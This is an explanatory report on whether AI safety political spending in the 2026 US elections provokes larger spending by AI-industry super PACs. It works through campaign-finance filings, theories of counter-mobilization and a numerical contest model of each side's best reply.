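# Counter-mobilization: does AI safety political spending provoke larger spending by the AI industry?

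## The two spending networks and the dispute over AI rules

Since August 2025, two rival networks of political committees have raised money in the United States to influence the regulation of artificial intelligence. Leading the Future supports candidates who want light, national rules. Public First, which opened months later, supports candidates who want stricter ones. Much of the money on both sides comes from people who build AI or invest in it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total from the two networks in the 2026 congressional primaries at $50.7 million.

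Counter-mobilization is political organizing or spending by one side that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the other side's activity. The dispute over AI money is about how much counter-mobilization there is. Suppose donors who want stricter rules put another $50 million into an election. The industry's donors might add nothing because they had fixed their budget on other grounds, they might add $50 million too, or they might add more, in which case the first group's spending would have strengthened its opponent.

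Safety-aligned donors are people and organizations that fund political work for stricter AI rules. The largest disclosed funder among them is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic's account of its own motives calls for the same caution as the accounts of the other side's main funders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

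### Super PACs, nonprofits and what they disclose

Most of the election money moves through super PACs. They may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees, according to *Registering as a Super PAC* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. They may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Instead, they pay for independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Other filers* defines as communications that expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate.

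Super PACs disclose their spending much sooner than they disclose their donors. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of filings, a group has 48 hours to report an independent expenditure that reaches $10,000, and during the final 20 days of a campaign it has 24 hours to report one that reaches $1,000. Donors' names appear in periodic reports, which are filed quarterly or monthly in an election year and less often in other years. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million on September 12, 2025, and the gift first appeared in the committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on January 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that even these reports may not reveal the original source of a contribution, as when a nonprofit gives the money and the super PAC names only the nonprofit.

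That nonprofit is usually a 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, and does not have to name its donors publicly. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that tax rules forbid it to make campaigning for or against candidates its "primary" activity. Lawyers have typically taken this to mean that campaigning must make up less than half of its spending. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, ran an ad that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it does not necessarily count as political activity under that limit.

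An opponent deciding how much to raise therefore has good information about ads already on the air, old information about who paid for them, and often no information about the nonprofits.

### One federal standard or many state laws

The two networks disagree mainly about who should write the rules for AI. States moved first, and California, Colorado, Texas and Utah have all passed laws that set some rules for AI in the private sector, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which, according to the Los Angeles Times, requires major AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents promptly. Its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and the two networks together spent more on his primary than on any other race.

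The industry wants a single federal standard that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Its main argument is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The bill count is better evidence, but it covers AI legislation of every kind, little of which concerns the developers of the largest models.

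Safety-aligned donors do not object to federal law itself. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it listed a robust federal framework among the group's priorities, along with opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards." The main dispute is whether a federal law would bar states from demanding more or set a minimum that stricter state laws could exceed.

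Going into 2027, Congress has not settled the main question between the two sides, which is whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the other routes the administration then tried. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and a legislative framework followed in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July. None of these is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident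 reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began to rewrite that clause as a federal minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

### Leading the Future

SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) named the first backers: a16z, Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Two political strategists, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run the network. Its launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2025), promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain AI superiority, along with the politicians who support them. Vlasto and Moffatt also described "a vast force out there" that wants to slow AI down. This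 implies that the network was formed in response to its opponents, a claim that needs support from records of who spent what before the launch.

The main committee collects the large checks and passes money to two others, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker of political money, describes the network as an explicit copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised and announced its money in advance, partly to discourage opponents from entering, and used it to oppose hostile candidates and support friendly ones in both parties. In mid-October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers.

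Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), ordered more than $5 million of television ads in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas in the autumn of 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. The Ohio ads praised data centers, a leading issue in that year's Senate race, but endorsed neither candidate.

Of the roughly $76 million that Citation Needed attributes to named donors, about 99 percent came from two sources: a16z and its two founders gave $50 million, and the Brockmans, a married couple, gave $25 million. How much disclosed money this network spends in response to AI safety spending therefore depends on these donors.

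### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, lead Public First. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes a structure similar to that of its rival, Leading the Future, with a main super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic candidates, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Leading the Future's largest known donors gave to a super PAC in their own names. But Public First's parent is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which by the spring of 2026 had moved at least $5.5 million from donors it does not name into the three super PACs, according to calculations from the filings in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

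None of that $5.5 million came from Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and the press widely assumed the gift was election money. Anthropic did not disclose that it had restricted the money until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When it announced a second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if a 501(c)(4) must keep its campaigning below half of its spending, every Anthropic dollar that pays for public education raises the amount the group may spend on candidates from other donors' gifts.

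Anthropic's staff have also given to the super PACs directly. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and five employees gave about $2.2 million between them. Outside the company, the largest individual gift that Transformer found was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley.

Besides its position on preemption, Public First Action says it supports transparency rules for the developers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its own business. Anthropic replies that the rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both could be true, because a rule that burdens every large developer can still benefit the one best prepared to comply.

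Smaller groups are also active. Meta confirmed its own California super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on it, according to Particle News. Guardrails Alliance, another challenger to Leading the Future, launched in June 2026 with $5 million, mostly from tech workers and labor unions, and a goal of $15 million (Miller, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics*). Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda.

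### Why the published totals disagree

News reports on these networks give totals that differ by tens of millions of dollars. Some count pledges, while others count receipts, meaning money that has reached a committee. Some include transfers between sister committees. Independent expenditures are separate from both pledges and receipts, and FEC totals exclude most nonprofit spending.

Reported totals for Leading the Future vary. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that in the spring of 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Truthdig, citing FEC filings, later put the super PAC's contributions at $125.79 million as of October 29. That figure happens to be close to the $125 million the network had earlier claimed to have raised.

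The match is probably an accident. Truthdig's breakdown has $50 million from a16z, $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans. The committee's report for 2025 lists a $25 million gift from a16z, then $12.5 million each under Andreessen's and Horowitz's names, labeled "partnership attribution." Those two entries assign the firm's gift to its partners and add no new money. The report's total of $50.1 million is correct only if a16z's $25 million is counted once. The firm gave another $25 million in early 2026, so adding the attributions inflates Truthdig's sum by $50 million. Without them, the sum is about $75.8 million, the same as the combined receipts in Citation Needed's *Networks*. The Los Angeles Times seems to make the same mistake in its figure of $100 million "tied to" the firm.

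The gap between the announced total and the filings is therefore about $64 million, not $14 million. Some of that money may have gone to Build American AI, which reports no donors, and some may have been pledged but not paid. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million pledge in September 2026. It is not public whether the $140 million included that pledge.

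Transfers distort the picture in both directions, as Citation Needed's figures from late 2026 show.

| Committee | Role | Raised | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Main super PAC | $75.1M | none |
| Think Big | Democratic candidates | $5.5M | $18.5M |
| American Mission | Republican candidates | $0.25M | $16.3M |
| Building the Future | Pro-data-center candidates | $0 | $2.5M |
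| Public First | Main super PAC | $4.9M | none |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democratic candidates | $2.9M | $16.0M |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Republican candidates | $5.1M | $7.4M |

American Mission could spend $16.3 million on receipts of $250,000 because the main committee supplied the rest. Adding that money to the main committee's receipts counts it twice. Citation Needed may have done this, since its combined total for the network rose from $75.8 million in July to $80.8 million, while the donors it lists still add up to about $76 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows Building the Future with $2.51 million of independent expenditures and nothing raised, because the spending figure runs to December 1 and the fundraising figure stops at September 30.

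Public First's totals need the same care. In the spring of 2026 Carson said that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, while the network's three super PACs together reported less than $3 million. If Anthropic's first $20 million was still unspent, a large part of that $50 million could not go into elections. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI developers and their backers at over $180 million, but this total combines Anthropic's money with that of its opponents, so it doesn't show how much each side gave.

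The usable figures for judging whether one side's money prompted the other's are receipts from outside donors, counted once, and independent expenditures. Pledges matter because an opponent may raise money in response to one even if it is never paid.

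## What it means for one side's spending to provoke the other's

Campaign filings show how much the donors behind Leading the Future gave. They can't show how much the same donors would have given if Public First and its supporters had spent less. The claim that safety money provokes industry money depends on that unobserved amount. Provoked spending is the difference between the two:

*provoked spending = what the industry spent − what it would have spent had safety-aligned donors spent less*

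Whatever remains is baseline spending. The word "less" needs a number before the definition gives an answer, as an invented example shows.

| Safety-aligned donors spend | The industry spends |
|---|---|
| $0 | $60M |
| $10M | $85M |
| $40M | $100M |

Researchers can observe only the last row and have to estimate the other two. Compared with no safety spending at all, the safety side's $40 million provoked $40 million in industry spending, or a dollar per dollar. But the first $10 million provoked $25 million, and the next $30 million provoked only $15 million, or 50 cents per dollar. A donor deciding whether to add to a campaign already under way needs the 50-cent figure, but the full $40 million is relevant to whether the safety side should have entered elections at all.

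Provoked spending can also be negative. If safety-aligned donors put enough money behind a candidate, the industry may give up on the race and spend less than it otherwise would, which is the effect a war chest is supposed to have.

The industry's total has to include every kind of political spending. If a company moves $5 million from lobbying to campaign ads because safety-aligned donors have bought ads, its super PAC's filings show a $5 million increase, although the company is spending no more on politics than before. Filings also show a rise in June if a donor sends a gift then instead of in October as planned. Either change might hurt the safety side, since the money may have more effect when it is spent on ads or given earlier, but neither adds to the industry's total spending.

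### Four causes that look like provocation

Industry spending can rise alongside safety spending, or soon after it, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety-aligned donors' money.

When both sides' spending rises together without one provoking the other, the most ordinary explanation is a common cause. Suppose a state senator introduces a bill to require outside audits of large AI developers. Within a month, a safety group raises $3 million to pass it and a trade association raises $8 million to defeat it. The association wants to avoid the audits and would have raised the $8 million even if the safety group had raised nothing, so the safety group's spending provoked none of it.

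Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups and found that both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, which suddenly draw attention to an issue. Growth on both sides at the same time therefore doesn't show that either was reacting to the other. Baumgartner and colleagues (2011) likewise connect the amount of lobbying in Congress to government activity, reporting that more presidential action reduces it in policy areas that presidents dominate. Such a change in government activity can move every group's budget at once.

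One side may raise money in response to spending it expects from the other, even if that spending never happens. Suppose AI investors hear that a billionaire plans to fund pro-safety candidates next year, and they immediately raise $40 million. The billionaire then loses interest and gives nothing. No cut in next year's safety spending could have changed what the investors had already raised. But if they based their expectations on the billionaire's gifts in earlier elections, those gifts provoked some of the $40 million. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many years the comparison covers.

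Sometimes an industry spends because it is copying another industry's tactic. Suppose the makers of delivery drones watch another industry's super PAC defeat a hostile committee chair. They hire the same consultants and put $30 million into a similar super PAC, although nobody is spending against them. Imitation is a serious possibility for AI as well, because Leading the Future is openly modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network.

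An industry may also spend in response to legislation. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to a death, and within weeks a legislature passes a liability law that no group has spent money on. AI firms then spend $15 million to unseat the law's sponsors. This may count as counter-mobilization, because the firms are mobilizing against what the sponsors did, but AI safety spending did not cause it.

Research on backlash gives good reason to take this last possibility seriously. Patashnik argues in *Countermobilization* that policies themselves stimulate backlash by imposing losses, overreaching or challenging arrangements people are strongly attached to. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, studied where organizations opposed to climate action appear, using data on more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018. Such organizations were more likely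 to exist in countries with more extensive environmental policies and institutions. Countries with higher oil revenues, higher emissions per person or more industry were no more likely to have them once the models accounted for other factors.

Furuta and Bromley think that governments provoke more opposition than activists do, because a law imposes costs, gives opponents one target and reaches more people than scattered campaigners do. Their results don't fully separate the effects of governments and activists, because one of their four measures of a country's environmental commitment is its number of environmental organizations, so the index combining all four mixes activism with law. The study also records whether an opposing organization existed, but not how much it spent.

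A law is a separate cause of industry spending only if it would have passed without safety money. If safety-aligned donors paid for the campaign that got the bill passed, their money led to the law and the law led to the industry's spending, so that spending counts as provoked. The same applies to the audit bill in the first example. To decide whether a bill is a separate cause, one has to know who paid to get it introduced.

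### Theories of how opponents mobilize each other

Political scientists proposed a mechanism for counter-mobilization long before super PACs existed. In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that groups form when economic or political change disturbs people's lives and makes them aware of a shared interest. As Walker (1983) summarizes in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the new group may itself disturb the interests of others, who then form their own group, and waves of organizing follow until the system stabilizes, which lasts until the next disturbance.

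Truman's account therefore includes both a common cause and provocation. The original disturbance may mobilize several groups at once, and each group may then mobilize its opponents. The theory gives no way to tell how much of a group's activity comes from each, and it predicts new groups more readily than the size of their budgets.

Mancur Olson objected in 1965 that a threat to a common interest usually isn't enough to make people organize. People benefit from a group's work whether or not they contribute, so most leave the work to others. Walker's own evidence suggests that groups get around this with money from outside their membership. He surveyed national membership groups in 1980 and 1981, received 564 usable responses, and concluded that the groups' creation and survival depended even more on this money than on attracting members. For a cause with no group that would naturally pay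 for it, the availability of patrons may matter more than how serious the threat is.

Walker left corporations and unions out of his survey, so his findings apply more directly to a group like Public First Action than to the AI industry. Olson's free-rider problem is smaller for Leading the Future, which gets nearly all of its disclosed money from a16z and the Brockmans. A donor with a large enough stake may find it worthwhile to contribute even if no other company does. That makes counter-spending easier to organize than it would be, under Olson's theory, for a trade group of thousands of small firms.

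David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996) that a countermovement is likely to arise when a movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten the interests of some population, and when political allies are available to help the opposition. Spending is not one of these conditions, but a large gift matters if opponents take it as a sign that the movement is about to win, or if it buys a victory that threatens them. The theory would therefore predict little reaction to $20 million that accomplishes nothing visible, and possibly a strong reaction to $1 million that defeats a well-connected incumbent.

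Once both sides exist, their resources affect how long each can keep going. Laschever and Meyer found that the side with steadier revenue sustained its growth longer, and that the gun rights movement's financial advantages made it far less dependent on dramatic events. After a few decades, it may become almost impossible to tell who provoked whom. Staggenborg, in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, describes two movements that have both won and lost, and have survived for many decades. Each now sets its budget partly in response to what the other did years ago, and nobody can say much about what either would spend if the other had never existed. The AI networks are young enough that researchers can still estimate that baseline.

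Lobbying research comes closer to the question of money. Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed that groups do this to stop the other side from winning those legislators over. In their theory, a friendly legislator will vote the group's way if nobody lobbies them, so a group has a reason to lobby a friend only when its opponents may do so. They tested this on the 1987 Senate fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court and found that groups lobbied friendly senators mainly to counteract opposing groups' lobbying of the same senators. If that is right, each side provokes some of the other's lobbying, in the sense that it would not have happened otherwise.

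Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech objected in *The Multiple Ambiguities of "Counteractive Lobbying"* (1996) that the evidence was open to other interpretations. For example, both sides will lobby a senator whose vote might decide the outcome, even if neither knows what the other is doing. Austen-Smith and Wright defended their account in the same issue of the journal, in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996). Hall and Deardorff later argued that lobbying is a subsidy that helps allied legislators do work they already want to do. On this view, a group has good reason to lobby its friends even if it has no opponents.

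The Bork nomination was also an unusually large fight. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech 2001) analyzed more than 19,000 lobbying reports on a random sample of 137 issues. The median issue involved 15 groups, while eight issues involved more than 300 each. The top 5 percent of issues accounted for over 45 percent of the lobbying, and the bottom half for less than 3 percent. This pattern could arise because groups attract other groups or because a few bills matter to everyone. In either case, a finding from one famous confirmation fight may not apply to an ordinary bill, although it may apply fairly well to AI regulation in 2026.

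### Evidence that would identify provocation

Since nobody can observe the baseline, a case for provocation has to rest on indirect evidence.

The order of events is the easiest to check. If the industry committed its money before safety-aligned donors spent or announced anything, then their spending did not provoke it. If the industry committed its money afterward, that is much weaker evidence of provocation, because a bill may have prompted both sides to spend and the industry may have been slower. The dates in campaign filings can also mislead. A rival who relied on filings could not have reacted to the Brockmans' September 2025 gift until the end of the following January. The useful dates are when a donor learned what the other side was doing and when the donor decided to give, and these may come well before the payment.

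Donors and strategists also give their own reasons for spending, which deserve some weight because they know why they acted. But a strategist will probably raise more from investors by describing the safety movement as a rich, organized threat to their companies than by calling it small, and safety groups have the same incentive to exaggerate the industry's money to their own donors. Donors may also prefer to say they are defending themselves when they had planned to spend anyway. Private messages from before the decision would be better evidence than a launch statement, and so would an admission that hurts the person making it, such as a fundraiser telling donors that the other side has turned out to be weak.

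A third kind of evidence is where the money goes. If the industry enters a race only after safety-aligned donors do, and has no other reason to care about the candidates, provocation becomes more plausible. Outsiders can often reconstruct the order of spending in a single primary almost day by day from the rapid reports that super PACs file on their ads. However, this evidence has the same problem as the Bork data, because each network will want to spend in a close race involving a legislator who wrote an important AI law, whether or not the other does. And even if the industry did enter a race in reply, it may have taken the money from another race, leaving its total spending unchanged.

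Changes in one side's spending after its rival announces new money come closest to measuring the effect in dollars. Suppose Public First announces $50 million and the industry's receipts double in the next quarter. Political spending normally rises as an election approaches, so the increase should be compared with what the industry had scheduled before the announcement, or with the change in industries that faced no new opponent. Announcements also tend to coincide with other events that could affect spending, such as a vote in Congress. And if the industry announces a total in reply, that total may include money it had already pledged.

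The most convincing evidence would come from a change in safety spending that had nothing to do with AI policy. If a major safety donor lost a fortune in an unrelated business and stopped giving, while the bills in Congress stayed the same, a later fall in industry spending would be hard to explain unless safety spending had been provoking it. Such cases are rare in elections. Usually outside events and opponents' actions are mixed together, as in the gun debate. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around* attributes the growing attention to gun policy to supporters of regulation, who were mobilized by both regular mass shootings and opponents' efforts to relax gun laws, in combination with partisan polarization. Because the shootings and these efforts continued over the same years, a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't show how much each contributed.

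### The argument for restraint

The practical argument against safety spending in elections has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The industry notices money that safety-aligned donors spend.
2. Because of that money, the industry spends more than it otherwise would.
3. The added industry spending does the safety side more harm than the original money did it good.
4. Therefore safety-aligned donors should hold back.

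Premise 1 is easy to establish for a super PAC's election ads but less certain for money inside a 501(c)(4). How much attention the spending gets also depends on the issue. In the sample that Baumgartner and Leech studied, half of all issues together attracted less than 3 percent of the lobbying. Even modest spending on one of those issues might surprise the few people who follow it. In a national fight that already involves hundreds of groups, another $1 million may go unnoticed.

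The evidence on order, motives, races and amounts bears on premise 2, and so do the four look-alikes. If AI companies are mainly responding to legislation, as the climate research would suggest, then donors who stop buying ads but keep promoting strict bills will still face most of the opposition. The same is true if a common cause drives both sides' spending. In either case, holding back would save the donors money but wouldn't reduce the industry's spending, so the industry would outspend the safety side by more. Premise 2 also has to hold for the particular spending being considered. In the example at the start, the first $10 million provoked industry spending of two and a half times that amount, while the next $30 million provoked industry spending of half that amount.

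Premise 3 needs its own evidence, although supporters of restraint sometimes treat it as following from premise 2. Let *r* be the number of industry dollars that one safety dollar provokes, and let *k* be the harm each of those industry dollars does relative to the good the safety dollar does. Spending backfires only when *r* × *k* is greater than 1. If each safety dollar provokes two industry dollars, but voters have already seen so many industry ads that each new dollar does only 40 percent as much harm as a safety dollar does good, the product is 0.8 and the safety side still gains slightly. If each safety dollar provokes only 50 cents, but the industry spends it in a contest where money is three times as effective, the product is 1.5 and the donors would have done better not to spend.

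Filings can help to estimate *r* but not *k*, which requires evidence on what political money achieves. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) examined how often business got what it wanted against different types of opponents, using a random sample of 98 policy issues from 1998 to 2002. This design suits the question because it measures outcomes and doesn't favor famous fights. It still wouldn't settle premise 3 for AI, because opponents choose which fights to join. If business loses more often when citizen groups oppose it, the groups may have caused the losses, or they may have picked fights they were likely to win. Lobbying also differs from buying ads in a primary, where voters decide the result.

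The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Holding back reduces the industry's spending only if the industry is reacting to that particular donor, and other safety-aligned donors may spend enough to provoke it anyway. The donor may also be able to spend the same money in a way that provokes less. And if a retreat led AI investors to believe that a large enough war chest persuades safety-aligned donors to stay out of elections, the investors would have a reason to raise one every two years.

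The same premises apply to the industry. If the industry's money persuaded donors to fund Guardrails Alliance, then Leading the Future provoked some of the spending against it. If safety-aligned donors should hold back for fear of a reply, so should a16z and the Brockmans, unless one side's reply is much larger or more effective than the other's.

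## How much a rival should spend in reply: a model with numbers

Whether safety spending backfires depends on how many industry dollars each safety dollar provokes and how much harm each industry dollar does. Economists have a simple model of contests for calculating both numbers from each side's stake, meaning how much winning the policy dispute is worth to it, financially or otherwise. The model leaves out a great deal, but it suggests why the same $10 million might provoke a large reply in one setting and none in another.

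Gordon Tullock proposed this model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), an essay on spending money to obtain favors from government. In the model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither side gets its money back. If the industry spends $30 million and safety-aligned donors spend $10 million, the industry has a 75% chance of winning.

### The best reply

Suppose a side with stake *V* spends *y* while its rival spends *x*. On average it wins *Vy*/(*x* + *y*), and it pays *y* whatever happens. One more dollar raises its average winnings by *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)², so it should keep adding money until that amount has fallen to exactly one dollar. Solving for *y* gives the best reply, the amount a side would choose to spend given what the other side spends:

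*best reply = √(Vx) − x*

The best reply rises with the rival's spending until *x* reaches a quarter of *V*, then falls, reaching zero when *x* equals *V*. Against a very small rival, a little money makes winning nearly certain. Each dollar makes the most difference when the two sides are evenly matched. Against a very large rival, a dollar adds too little to the chance of winning to be worth spending. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) gives the same pattern for a wider class of contests, with the peak where the two sides' efforts are equally effective.

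Suppose winning is worth $400 million to the industry and $100 million to the safety side. These stakes are invented, and the real ones are much harder to estimate. If both sides choose their spending at the same time, the only amounts that are best replies to each other are $64 million for the industry and $16 million for the safety side. The industry's best reply to 16 is √(400 × 16) − 16 = 64, and the safety side's best reply to 64 is √(100 × 64) − 64 = 16. The industry then wins 80 percent of the time.

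The industry's replies to other amounts follow from the same formula. The last column is the safety side's average winnings minus what it spends.

| Safety side spends | Industry's best reply | Safety side's chance | Safety side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | $19M | 5% | $4M |
| $6.25M | $43.75M | 12.5% | $6.25M |
| $16M | $64M | 20% | $4M |
| $30M | $79.5M | 27% | −$2.6M |
| $100M | $100M | 50% | −$50M |
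| $200M | $83M | 71% | −$129M |

If safety spending rises from $16 million to $30 million, the industry's best reply rises from $64 million to about $80 million, roughly matching the increase. The reply per dollar shrinks as safety spending grows. At $16 million, one more safety dollar provokes about $1.50 from the industry. As safety spending rises from $30 million to $100 million, the industry adds only about $20 million, and above $100 million it starts to cut back.

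Even when the industry roughly matches the increase, the safety side's chance rises from 20 to 27 percent, because the safety side started with much less. In the terms used earlier, *r* is 1.5 at the starting point and *k* is only 0.25, because a dollar added to $64 million has a quarter of the effect of a dollar added to $16 million. Their product is 0.375, and in this model it stays below one half at every level of spending. So a reply that serves the industry's own interest never lowers the safety side's chance. For that to happen, the industry would have to spend more than its own interest justifies, or the safety side's spending would have to damage its own cause.

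The extra spending can still cost more than it is worth. The additional $14 million raises the safety side's chance of winning by about 7 points, which is worth $7.4 million to a side with a $100 million stake. This is a weaker argument for restraint than the claim that the reply is self-defeating.

The same formula gives the safety side's best reply to industry spending. That reply peaks at $25 million, when the industry also spends $25 million, and falls as the industry spends more. If the industry went from $64 million to $80 million, the safety side should cut its own spending from $16 million to about $9 million. In a contest this unequal, the safety side should spend less when the industry spends more, even though the industry's best reply to more safety spending is to increase its own.

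### Committing first

The amounts change if one side commits its money before the other decides. Suppose the safety side spends first and knows how the industry will reply. After that reply, the safety side's chance of winning is √(*x*/400), so it must spend four times as much to double its chance. Its net gain is largest when it spends $6.25 million, and the industry then spends $43.75 million.

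If the industry goes first, it can commit $100 million. The safety side's best reply is then √(100 × 100) − 100, or zero, because any dollar it spent would add less than a dollar to its average winnings. A war chest announced in advance, like that of the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, follows the same logic.

| Order | Safety side spends | Industry spends | Safety side's chance | Safety side's net gain | Industry's net gain |
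|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | $16M | $64M | 20% | $4M | $256M |
| Safety side first | $6.25M | $43.75M | 12.5% | $6.25M | $306.25M |
| Industry first | $0 | $100M | 0% | $0 | $300M |

The example agrees with *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit 1987), which found that a favorite who can commit first will spend more than it would if both sides chose at once, while an underdog will spend less. A comment on that article (Baik and Shogren 2008, first published in 1992) defines the favorite as the side whose chance of winning exceeds one half when both choose at once. As Morgan and Várdy summarize it, the comment questions whether the favorite would want to go first, because the favorite prefers to go second and the underdog prefers to go first. In the table, the industry does slightly better by waiting ($306 million against $300 million), and the safety side does best by moving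 early with a small sum. Wolfgang Leininger reached the same conclusion in 1993, and *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) adds from his results that total spending is lower in this order than when both sides choose at once. In the example, total spending is $50 million instead of $80 million.

Both sides are better off when the safety side spends first, but only because the model counts unspent money as a gain. Spending first saves the safety side's donors $9.75 million but lowers their chance of winning from 20 to 12.5 percent. They should accept that trade if they could do as much good with the savings, but not if they have set the money aside for this fight and would otherwise leave it idle.

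Even knowing the figures in the table, the industry might still build the war chest. Waiting is worth only $6 million more, and only if the safety side chooses a small sum and sticks to it, while the war chest makes winning certain. But spending enough to shut the safety side out is the industry's best first move only when its stake is at least twice the safety side's.

To deter safety donors, the industry must also be committed to spending the $100 million. If it has only raised the money and the safety side enters with $6.25 million, the industry's best reply is still to spend $43.75 million and keep the rest. Safety donors who foresee this have no reason to stay out. Money in a super PAC has few uses outside politics, which makes the threat to spend it all more believable, but the committee can save it for the next election.

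Committing first also works only if opponents can see the commitment. Morgan and Várdy show that it loses all its value if the second side must pay anything to find out what the first side spent. If safety donors can work out what the industry would choose, they won't pay to check. The industry then gains nothing by spending more than its ordinary best reply, and the two sides return to spending $64 million and $16 million. This result depends on each side knowing the other's stake exactly, so that checking would reveal nothing new. Real donors are less certain and would probably check. Still, the result suggests that money held in a 501(c)(4), which opponents can't easily see, makes a poor war chest.

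Morgan and Várdy contrast the contest with a rank-order tournament, a model in which luck adds to or subtracts from each side's effort and the better result wins. In the tournament, commitment keeps its full value if the second side can easily observe the first side's result, as a long jumper can see how far a rival jumped. An incumbent's defeat in an early primary is closer to such a result than an announced fundraising total is.

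*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), a laboratory test of unequal contests, gives the theory partial support. Favorites who moved first did overspend relative to the case in which both sides moved at once, and total spending was higher too. Underdogs often, but not always, chose the best reply.

### When the industry's dollars persuade less

So far the model has assumed that each side's dollars are equally effective. Suppose instead that voters dislike the industry's cause, and each industry dollar persuades only half as well as a safety dollar. The industry's $64 million then has the same effect as $32 million of safety spending.

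In the model, the industry spends more when its ads work less well. When both sides choose at once, the industry spends about $89 million and the safety side about $22 million, up from $64 million and $16 million before the discount. Both sides spend more because the discount makes the contest closer, raising the safety side's chance of winning from 20 to 33 percent. The industry still outspends the safety side four to one, because in this model the ratio of spending always equals the ratio of stakes. A safety group that makes the industry's position less popular should therefore expect and welcome a larger reply.

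Deterrence now costs the industry twice as much. It has to commit $200 million to have the effect of the $100 million needed to keep the safety side out, and it nets $200 million. If it waits for the safety side to go first, it nets $225 million. In this example, if industry dollars were less than half as persuasive as the safety side's, the industry would not pay to shut the safety side out completely, even if it had to go first.

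*The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox 2024) estimates that in House general elections super PACs win fewer votes per dollar than candidates' own committees do. Both AI networks work mainly through super PACs, so this disadvantage applies to both. It would leave the amounts in the example unchanged, because they would change only if the disadvantage differed between the two sides.

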